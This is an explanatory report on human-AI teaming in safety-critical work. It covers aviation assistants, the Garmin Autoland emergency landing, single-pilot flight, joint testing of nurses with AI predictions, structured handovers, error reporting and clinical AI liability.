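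### Cockpit and tower assistants in development

HAIKU, a European research project, has developed AI prototypes for simulations with licensed pilots and controllers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes three that work closely with a person.

The first helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. The AI directs the pilot to the instruments that matter, and the pilot stays in charge. Such guidance could have helped the crew of Air France 447. But just after a shock, the pilot is also least able to notice if the AI points to the wrong instrument.

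The second helps a crew choose another airport after the weather worsens or the destination closes. It considers runway length, fuel, distance and passengers' connections, and the crew can negotiate with it. Its suggestions are harder to check than a single warning because a crew would need to know which factors the AI considered and how it weighted each.

The third carries out repetitive tasks for a controller who runs an airport tower remotely. It can take some actions unless the controller vetoes them. This saves time, but a controller who stays silent may agree with the action or may not have noticed it. If the controller hasn't noticed, the team lacks common ground and the AI acts without real agreement.

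The project's researchers compiled 165 human factors requirements in eight areas, from design to an organisation's readiness, and applied them to the three prototypes. The design teams accepted the approach, and it worked for prototypes at different stages of development. This supports using the requirements as a design method, but it doesn't show that pilots or controllers make fewer errors with the assistants. Testing that would require comparing their performance with and without the assistants, including when the AI is wrong.

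The paper also argues for starting early because AI may change too quickly for designers to learn from accidents, as they partly did with the first computerised cockpits.

Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues asked 20 people from JARVIS, a European project building assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports, about the difficulties they faced. The participants questioned whether their systems needed to be teammates or would work better as tools. They also asked how to give users enough trust in a system and how to make interaction between people and AI run smoothly. The researchers concluded that automation was not yet capable enough to be an effective teammate.

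The workshop lasted only 25 minutes, and the group that listed the most problems won a badge. This made it useful for collecting concerns but poor for judging which were most serious. However, the concerns match a dilemma that Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues found in earlier research. Users who trust an AI too much stop checking it, while those who trust it too little have to do their own job and also check the AI's work.

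Showing users more of the AI's reasoning has not been a reliable remedy. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues cite two experiments that compared three levels of information. The lowest level showed only what the system was doing and intended to do, the second added its reasons, and the third also added its predictions and how uncertain they were. More information did not always improve results, and researchers found something similar when they gave doctors explanations of AI predictions.

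### The King Air that announced an incapacitated pilot

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Autoland took control, selected an airport near Denver and landed the plane there safely. Garmin confirmed that this was the system's first complete use in a real emergency.

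On the way, a synthetic voice gave the aircraft's registration and the words "pilot incapacitation". It then gave the aircraft's position, the runway and the time to landing, 19 minutes, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. But the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots had immediately put on oxygen masks and deliberately left Autoland on. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* says the operator blamed the automated messages for early reports that the pilots could not fly.

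The official statements don't establish the pilots' condition. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, Autoland had been activated and the agency was investigating. The NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. The strongest support for the operator's account is a recording by Max Trescott, a pilot flying nearby. According to The Air Current, one of the King Air's pilots can be heard on it explaining that they could communicate only on the emergency frequency.

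So the announcement was almost certainly wrong. Autoland had taken over because of low cabin pressure, and nobody had cancelled it. This would happen whether the pilots were unconscious or were awake and had decided to let the system fly, but the message presented one of these explanations as fact.

Controllers had good reason to believe the message that the pilot was incapacitated. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, warned them that an aircraft under Autoland might not answer. It lists what the system may transmit, including the activation, position, runway and time to landing. The pilots' condition is not on the list, but the sample message beneath it includes the words "pilot incapacitation". A message such as "Emergency Autoland active, crew condition unknown" would have given controllers the same practical information without the false claim.

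The landing succeeded partly because the mistake concerned the pilots' condition, which controllers did not need to know. The message gave them the position, runway and arrival time they needed to keep other aircraft away, and the airport's controller closed the airport to other traffic for the landing. That precaution was right whether the pilots were unconscious or watching the instruments. Autoland also needed no help from the crew or controllers to fly the approach, brake and shut down the engines.

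The same misunderstanding could have mattered if something had gone wrong on the ground. Autoland does not check for closed runways or vehicles on them, and it cannot break off a landing and try again. Conscious pilots could have disconnected it with one button and climbed away. But a controller who believed they were unconscious might not have thought to warn them, and the pilots could not have changed to the normal frequency while Autoland was active.

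Garmin had designed the radio and controls mainly for passengers with no flying experience. It wanted to keep them from touching anything that would disconnect the autopilot, and gave less thought to what a conscious pilot might need. The crew could only leave Autoland in control, with limited use of the radio, or take over all the work of flying themselves. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, and did not know why the cabin pressure had failed.

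The aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, though a captain may depart from the rules as far as an emergency requires. The limit matters because regulators accepted lower reliability for Autoland than they require of the automatic landing systems in airliners, which have two or three copies of important equipment. They accepted it because a flight whose pilot is incapacitated has little chance of ending well, as Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current.

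Suppose Autoland fails in 1 emergency in 1,000. If the pilots are unconscious, it saves nearly everyone who would otherwise die. If healthy pilots would crash in only 1 such emergency in 10,000, handing over control makes a crash ten times as likely. In bad weather over mountains, however, the pilots could be more likely to crash than Autoland. Garmin hasn't published the reliability figure needed to judge whether this crew made the safer choice, and one successful landing isn't enough to estimate it.

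More crews will face the same choice. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reported in October that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event, and the FAA said changes to training and procedures might follow.

Controllers also have to deal with emergency systems that behave differently from one another. After detecting low cabin pressure, some Dassault jets turn 90 degrees left and descend. An Airbus A350 following a programmed route moves about three nautical miles to the right of it, but only if the crew hasn't responded within 15 seconds. Garmin's system normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds before turning towards an airport. The Airbus and Garmin systems both transmit 7700, the general emergency code, so a controller can't tell from the code alone which way the aircraft will go. IFATCA points out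 that there is no standard international phrase for announcing that an automated emergency system has taken over.

### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

Autoland was designed for aircraft that may have only one pilot. The proposal to reduce airliner crews raises the same problem on a larger scale. In one version, two pilots would take off and land, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In the other, a single pilot would fly the whole trip.

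Airbus and Dassault have explored flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise. They argue that a modern aircraft needs little action from the crew for much of a long flight, and that better automation could monitor the systems and the pilot's condition. Airlines could carry fewer pilots on routes that now need three or four, and those on board could take longer rests. Supporters can also cite the experiments on automation bias, in which a second crew member did not reduce errors.

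Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, want two pilots at the controls. A second pilot can take over if the first falls ill, and can share the work when several things fail at once. Two people also catch ordinary slips unrelated to automation bias, such as a wrong altitude or a missed radio call.

A simple calculation shows how much the automation would have to do. The usual target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If *p* is the chance per hour that the only pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated, and *q* is the chance that the backup then fails, the design needs

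*p* × *q* ≤ 1 in 1,000,000,000

Suppose that a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million hours. The backup could then fail in no more than one in 1,000 such emergencies. With two pilots, both would become incapacitated in the same hour only once in a trillion hours if the causes were independent. Some causes, such as a loss of cabin pressure, affect both pilots. But a second pilot is good protection if the other has a heart attack, and the automation has to provide that protection when a pilot flies alone.

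In 2025 a study commissioned by EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, flying with one pilot in the cruise could not be shown to be as safe as flying with two. The difficulties included pilot incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess (sleep inertia) that would slow a resting pilot called back to the controls. The finding is a strong argument against allowing the practice now, but it leaves open whether a cockpit designed for one pilot could make it as safe as two-pilot flying.

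IFATCA advises two European projects, SOLO and RESPONSE, that study how controllers should handle an aircraft whose only pilot is incapacitated. Airbus coordinates SOLO, which ran simulations at the end of 2025. In some of them, the German air traffic service tested different times for closing the runway to other aircraft, including when the emergency aircraft was still 25 nautical miles away. At an average of 180 knots, the aircraft would take more than eight minutes to reach the runway, and closing it for that long would considerably disrupt a busy airport. Closing it later would leave less time to clear an obstruction that the aircraft could not detect.

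SOLO's advisers have also discussed a transponder code to indicate that an aircraft's pilot is incapacitated. Controllers would see the emergency at once and know not to expect a reply. But if the aircraft sent the code whenever its emergency system took over, controllers' screens could wrongly show a conscious pilot as incapacitated, as happened with the King Air. The system would need a way to check whether the pilot was conscious, or a second code for when the pilot's condition was unknown.

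## 2020–2026: Testing the team, reporting errors and assigning responsibility

SOLO's simulations have controllers work with an automated emergency system before any airliner depends on one. Most safety evaluations of AI instead examine the software and its users separately, according to *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). In the 1990s, David Woods and Nadine Sarter argued that cockpit accidents came from poor coordination between crew and automation. If so, testing either one alone will miss the problem. In 2020, Woods and his colleagues at Ohio State University began developing a form of joint testing, which measures how people and an AI system perform together, including when the AI is wrong.

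### The nurse experiment

In June 2025 the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published a test of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each one was to need urgent care. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Every case included a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the researchers varied what an AI added to the chart.

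| Condition | What the AI added to the chart |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Prediction | The percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with a solid red bar |
| Annotations | Marks on the data most relevant to the patient's condition |
| Both | The prediction and the annotations |

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

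These percentages can't be changes in the share of patients whom participants judged correctly, because that share cannot fall by more than 100%. They describe a score based on the concern ratings. Neither the researchers' article nor the university's account gives the formula, but two simple scores would allow such a result. One is the gap between a nurse's average concern for emergency patients and for the rest. The other is the average distance between a nurse's rating and the ideal one. With invented starting values of 3 points, the percentages would work out as follows:

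| Possible score | Without AI | 60% better | 120% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between emergency and other patients (larger is better) | 3.0 | 4.8 | −0.6 |
| Distance from the ideal rating (smaller is better) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The first score would mean that nurses with misleading predictions worried slightly more about stable patients than about those in danger, and the second that their errors more than doubled. Both fit the researchers' remark that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Neither score shows how many patients would have been harmed, because the participants only rated cases and didn't treat anyone.

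Participants without AI easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but participants who saw a misleading prediction on these cases got them wrong. The results without AI might have suggested that nurses would correct the algorithm on such cases, and a calculation like Radpour's, which multiplies the person's miss rate by the AI's, would have predicted a safe team.

The participants also had the evidence they needed to reject the predictions. The chart was always on the screen, and in one condition the annotations pointed to the relevant data, even when those data did not support the prediction. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar effect to predictions, but a weaker one. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the red bar "swept everything else away". Later analyses by Morey and colleagues suggested that participants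 could not reliably tell when a prediction was right. The researchers don't think the participants were lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the AI.

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how an experienced ward team would perform. However, the analysis did account for differences in clinical experience, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study also followed many wrong suggestions. Participants could not walk to the bedside or ask a colleague, so the test was more like a remote monitoring centre than a ward. The large number of participants makes the results precise for these ten cases, but another ten patients could produce quite different percentages.

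### What an average hides

Suppose that an AI's predictions are always either as good or as misleading as the extremes in the experiment. Nurses then do 60% better or 108% worse, the midpoints of the two ranges. If *q* is the share of predictions that mislead,

*average change = 60% × (1 − q) − 108% × q*

If one prediction in ten is misleading, nurses' performance improves by 43% on average. The average effect stays positive until more than 36% of predictions are misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the system, and might never learn that in one case out of ten its nurses would do far worse than without AI.

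The average also gives every change in the score equal weight, even though too little concern about a failing patient can be fatal and too much about a stable one wastes some time. If losing a point because of a misleading prediction did 20 times as much harm as gaining a point did good, the system would do more harm than good once about 3% of its predictions were misleading.

But a hospital needs to know the average result, or at least how often each kind of case occurs. A joint test shows what happens when the AI is wrong on cases that researchers picked for that purpose, but not how often it is wrong in practice. The Swedish breast-screening trial provided that kind of information by counting cancers among women in ordinary care. A system could do badly in a joint test and still save lives overall if its failures were rare enough. The hospital could then use the joint test to identify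 which failures its staff need help with.

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for either kind of measurement. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. The Stanford doctors who used AI to draft discharge summaries also overestimated how much time it saved them.

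### The cost of testing people and AI together

A joint test needs clinicians, a realistic display, cases that are hard for different reasons, and someone who can analyse the results, whereas a developer can run an algorithm on thousands of stored cases in an afternoon. Morey and colleagues call joint testing expensive and slow by comparison. Most of their earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, and they recruited the nursing students through a course activity. They are writing software and a step-by-step guide so that other teams can run simpler joint tests earlier, while a product is still cheap to change.

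Choosing the cases deliberately keeps a test to a manageable size. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a nurse would have to review about 500 ordinary cases to see ten errors. A test designer can show the nurse ten errors in an hour. But seeing several errors in an hour may make the nurse more suspicious than in daily work, where a nurse may stop checking after 200 correct predictions in a row. A joint test could therefore underestimate how many errors people miss in daily work.

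No test covers every situation. Morey and colleagues warn developers against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, since a patch can create a new weakness. Boeing's change to the 777 autothrottle after the Asiana crash created one. Morey and colleagues would rather use test results to help professionals recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. Their three proposed rules are to test AI with people, to examine strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately, and not to rely on patches alone. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) presents the first two as minimum requirements for deployment.

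Morey and colleagues report that every joint test they have run revealed significant weaknesses in a system that had looked impressive by itself, and that organisations used the results to decide whether to accept the product, reject it or develop it further. They invented the method, so they have a stake in it, and finding weaknesses does not show that patients come to less harm. The case for joint testing is still strong, because the alternative is to guess how people will respond to wrong advice. Boeing guessed wrong about how pilots would react to MCAS, partly because its tests left out the alarms.

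### Plainer displays and a judgement before the advice

If people misread automation because displays name a mode without showing its consequences, designers could show the consequences. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Michael Feary and colleagues tested this on airline pilots in a flight simulator for NASA. Their display described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming its control modes. Pilots trained in how the automation managed climbs and descents did better than those without the training, and pilots with both the training and the new display did better still. No pilots used the new display without the training, so the experiment can't show how much the display would help by itself.

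A plain display is harder to design for software that learns, because its developers often can't explain briefly why it produced a score. They can at least show what information it lacks. In the first hour, a nurse would learn much more about a sepsis score from the message "No blood count yet, score unreliable" than from the number itself. The Ohio State researchers put this first in their preliminary list of design principles, which says a machine should convey how its picture of the world is wrong, even when it has no information that it is wrong. A program can't report an error it hasn't detected, but a person may notice the mismatch if the screen shows the program's inputs beside the patient's actual state. The principle is only a proposal so far, and Rayo says a design that follows it would still need a joint test.

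A second measure is to ask clinicians for their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. People seem to defend an answer once they have committed to it, which makes them less likely to accept good advice as well as bad.

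Clinicians who record their own answer first can still be misled by the AI. The endoscopists in the first section all diagnosed each lesion alone before seeing the tool's opinion, yet its wrong advice raised their error rate. Recording answers before and after the advice does let a hospital count how often the advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. Without the first answer, the hospital can't tell whether a doctor who agreed with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake alone. The procedure takes up clinicians' time, since they must answer every case before the AI can save them any work.

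### Structured handovers

People and software can also misinform each other during a task handover. The person leaving knows things that no computer has recorded but may forget or misremember others. A log is accurate about what it covers but leaves out conversations and intentions. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tested whether a program could combine the person's account with the log into a safer report for the next person.

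Thirteen students played a game in which they fetched medicine and carried messages for five patients on a map loosely based on a hospital floor. They had ten minutes, with a two-minute memory task in the middle to distract them, and nobody could finish the game. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen it. The computer logged their movements and deliveries but not what the characters told them.

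The program first turned the log and the student's written report into separate lists of simple facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1". It then compared the lists, marking each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict. Next, it removed facts that later events had made out of date. For example, if Lily needed a medicine and the log later recorded its delivery, the program removed the need. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote the handover report. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the raw log and the student's report and asked it to write the handover directly.

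One score measured how much searching each report would save a successor, and the other measured how much effort its false statements would waste. Both scores used units based on the game's layout and rules.

| Report | Searching saved (median) | Cost of false information (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 159 | 136 |
| Log only, through the structured program | Less than with both sources | 0 |
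| Both sources, through the structured program | 549 | 46 |
| Both sources, straight to the language model | Not significantly different from the structured report | 180 |

The direct summary was about as useful as the structured report but contained much more false information. It repeated the students' mistakes and added false details. Most of the errors left in the structured report came from the students and concerned things missing from the log, so they could not be checked against it.

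When the researchers counted false information three times as heavily as missing information, the log-only report had a lower weighted error total than the structured combination, at 275 against 370. They chose the weight of three and treat the total as descriptive. The result still shows that adding a person's account can make a handover worse if false statements are harmful enough. In a hospital, leaving out that account could do more harm than including it, because the missing facts might include a patient's new chest pain.

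The structure's advantage also depended on the model. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model that reasons before answering, the direct report had a total cost of 203 and the structured one 233, so the extra steps no longer helped. Bishop and colleagues argue that the structure is still valuable because a person can inspect the conflicts it finds, but the reports in the experiment did not show those conflicts or label each fact's source. The researchers suggest listing confirmed facts separately from the person's unconfirmed observations and advice, a sensible proposal they have not tested.

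Nobody received these handovers, so the experiment measured the reports but not how a successor would have used them. The evidence for structured handovers between people is better. Bishop and colleagues cite studies in which hospitals that introduced I-PASS, a fixed format for handing over patients at the end of a shift, had significantly fewer medical errors.

### How aviation and healthcare learn from errors

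Design measures can only address known failures. Under international rules, aviation accident investigations aim solely to prevent future accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. In the United States, the NTSB is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator's decisions, and it has legal power to obtain evidence. Recordings let its investigators compare what the automation did with what the crew said.

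Aviation also collects reports of errors that caused no accident. NASA, which can't punish anyone, has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. It removes names before releasing reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, so pilots have a reason to admit mistakes.

A report prevents an accident only if someone with the power to change a design or procedure acts on it in time, and these arrangements have failed to ensure that too. The Asiana instructor who had discovered the autothrottle's exception warned his students, but the warning never reached Boeing. The recommendations from the near miss over Japan reached ICAO only after the collision at Überlingen.

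Reports in healthcare are more scattered. Hospitals keep their own records, some send them to patient-safety organisations, and makers of medical devices report serious injuries to the FDA. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, says no central system tracks how often clinical AI gives misleading output or how often that output reaches a patient. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reported in August that ECRI had opened its problem-reporting network to such cases. The network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. It is free and confidential, and it accepts reports of errors that staff caught in time as well as those that reached a patient.

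ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and can publish warnings to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators. The network therefore resembles NASA's system more than the NTSB. As a private body, ECRI can't force a vendor to hand over its software or a hospital to hand over its records, and it can't grant anyone protection from punishment by an employer or regulator.

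In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counted how many outputs the respondents had seen. The 35% may be the most informative figure, because most respondents worked in safety or related roles and many still could not tell whether they had seen an error.

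A voluntary channel also receives a distorted sample:

*reports = errors × share that staff notice × share of noticed errors that staff report*

In the paediatric discharge trial, doctors corrected 18 of 22 unsupported additions but only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations, so wrong abbreviations outnumbered additions by four to one in the signed records. If the doctors had reported one in six of the errors they corrected, ECRI would have received three reports about additions and one about abbreviations, and an analyst would reasonably have concluded that additions were the bigger problem. Reports are a good way to learn that a kind of failure exists, but a hospital that wants to know how common it is has to check a sample of records itself.

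Staff may also keep quiet about errors they do notice. Heath, writing for TechTarget, lists ECRI's top threats to patient safety for 2026. The "AI diagnostic dilemma" ranked first, the failure to recognise and report harm fifth, and a culture of blame that hinders learning eighth. The last two are connected, because a nurse who expects punishment for accepting a wrong prediction has a good reason not to report it.

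### Who has to catch the error

Several rules and proposals now say what a clinician should do when an AI is wrong, and they divide the work differently.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance that relaxed its position on this exemption, allowing some software to offer a single recommendation without regulation when only one is clinically appropriate.

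A single answer is not necessarily riskier than a list. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 gave them five possible diagnoses. The weaker part of the exemption is its assumption that a clinician who can review the evidence will notice a mistake. The nurses in the joint test could see the patient's data, sometimes with the relevant parts marked, but many still followed misleading predictions. A developer can meet the condition by displaying the evidence, without showing that clinicians use it to catch errors.

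Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Morey and colleagues object that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how the AI changes the overseer's decisions. In late 2026 these duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally applied them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

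The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American physicians, published its own framework in October 2026, presenting it as a call for clear accountability. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they control so little of how others build and install it. Bruce (2026) adds in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses make one party to a contract pay the other's legal costs, so a vendor can use them to pass on the cost of its own product's mistakes.

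In November the AMA went further and asked for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers or vendors that require a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

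| | Clinician | Developer | Hospital or other user organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on exempt decision support | Reviews the basis for the recommendation | Makes that basis available for review | No specific role |
| EU AI Act | Interprets the output and overrides it when necessary | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Appoints overseers with competence, training and authority |
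| AMA's proposals | Uses the product as intended | Discloses limits, carries insurance and answers for its product's errors | Answers for errors of products it makes physicians use |

The AMA represents the physicians who would benefit from such a shield. Its representative Ehrenfeld told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would instead make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Ehrenfeld argued for shared liability, with responsibility going to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by how much the boards' principles emphasised physicians, and thought that hospitals that buy or install AI badly should bear some of the liability.

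Existing law can leave the clinician as the only party to hold responsible. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Other courts may decide differently. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

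A patient injured by AI may struggle to win a lawsuit against anyone. According to Medical Brief, Cohen said that patients could find it hard to learn how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the injury. The physician, hospital and developer may each blame the others, and their contracts may already have shifted liability among them. Michelle Mello of Stanford thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve such questions.

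Hospitals and manufacturers also disagree about who should look for faults after installation. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, because opaque software makes it hard for hospitals to find flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI in devices and opposes new monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but much of the AI in hospitals falls outside its definition of a device.

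### Oversight as a safeguard and as a way to assign blame

One argument for keeping a clinician in charge is that clinicians catch errors. Swedish doctors corrected most of the wrong heart-rhythm diagnoses that reached them, and the paediatric doctors removed most of the unsupported additions. A clinician can also examine the patient and get information that the software lacked. Patients can ask a doctor for reasons and expect the doctor to take responsibility for the answer.

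Critics reply that oversight often leaves a person to blame for errors they had no means of detecting. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A physician is in this position in one of the AMA's examples, where an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and the physician may have no way to check the data behind it. According to Bettelheim, legal and medical experts also warn that a triage system may misjudge how severe a case is without the attending doctor knowing. The doctor would then be unable to override the decision.

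The experiments support both sides, because how well people catch errors depends on the error. A rule that a clinician must review the output treats all errors alike, but the paediatric doctors usually caught unsupported additions and missed most wrong abbreviations. A hospital could measure what share of each important kind of error its staff catch, and claim that oversight protects patients only where that share is high. Where it is low, the hospital would need another defence, such as a separate check or a change to the software. This would cost money, and small hospitals could not run many joint tests alone. Developers could run them once for many hospitals, although the results might not apply to wards with different patients or fewer staff.

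Physicians shielded from liability might check less carefully, though the evidence is mixed. In the early experiments on automation bias, accountability reduced students' errors but did not significantly change airline pilots'. Neither experiment involved the threat of a lawsuit. The pilots' result suggests that professionals who already take their work seriously miss errors mainly because they don't see them, and the prospect of blame won't make a wrong abbreviation easier to see. A developer facing the same liability could change its program once so that it no longer expands ambiguous abbreviations.
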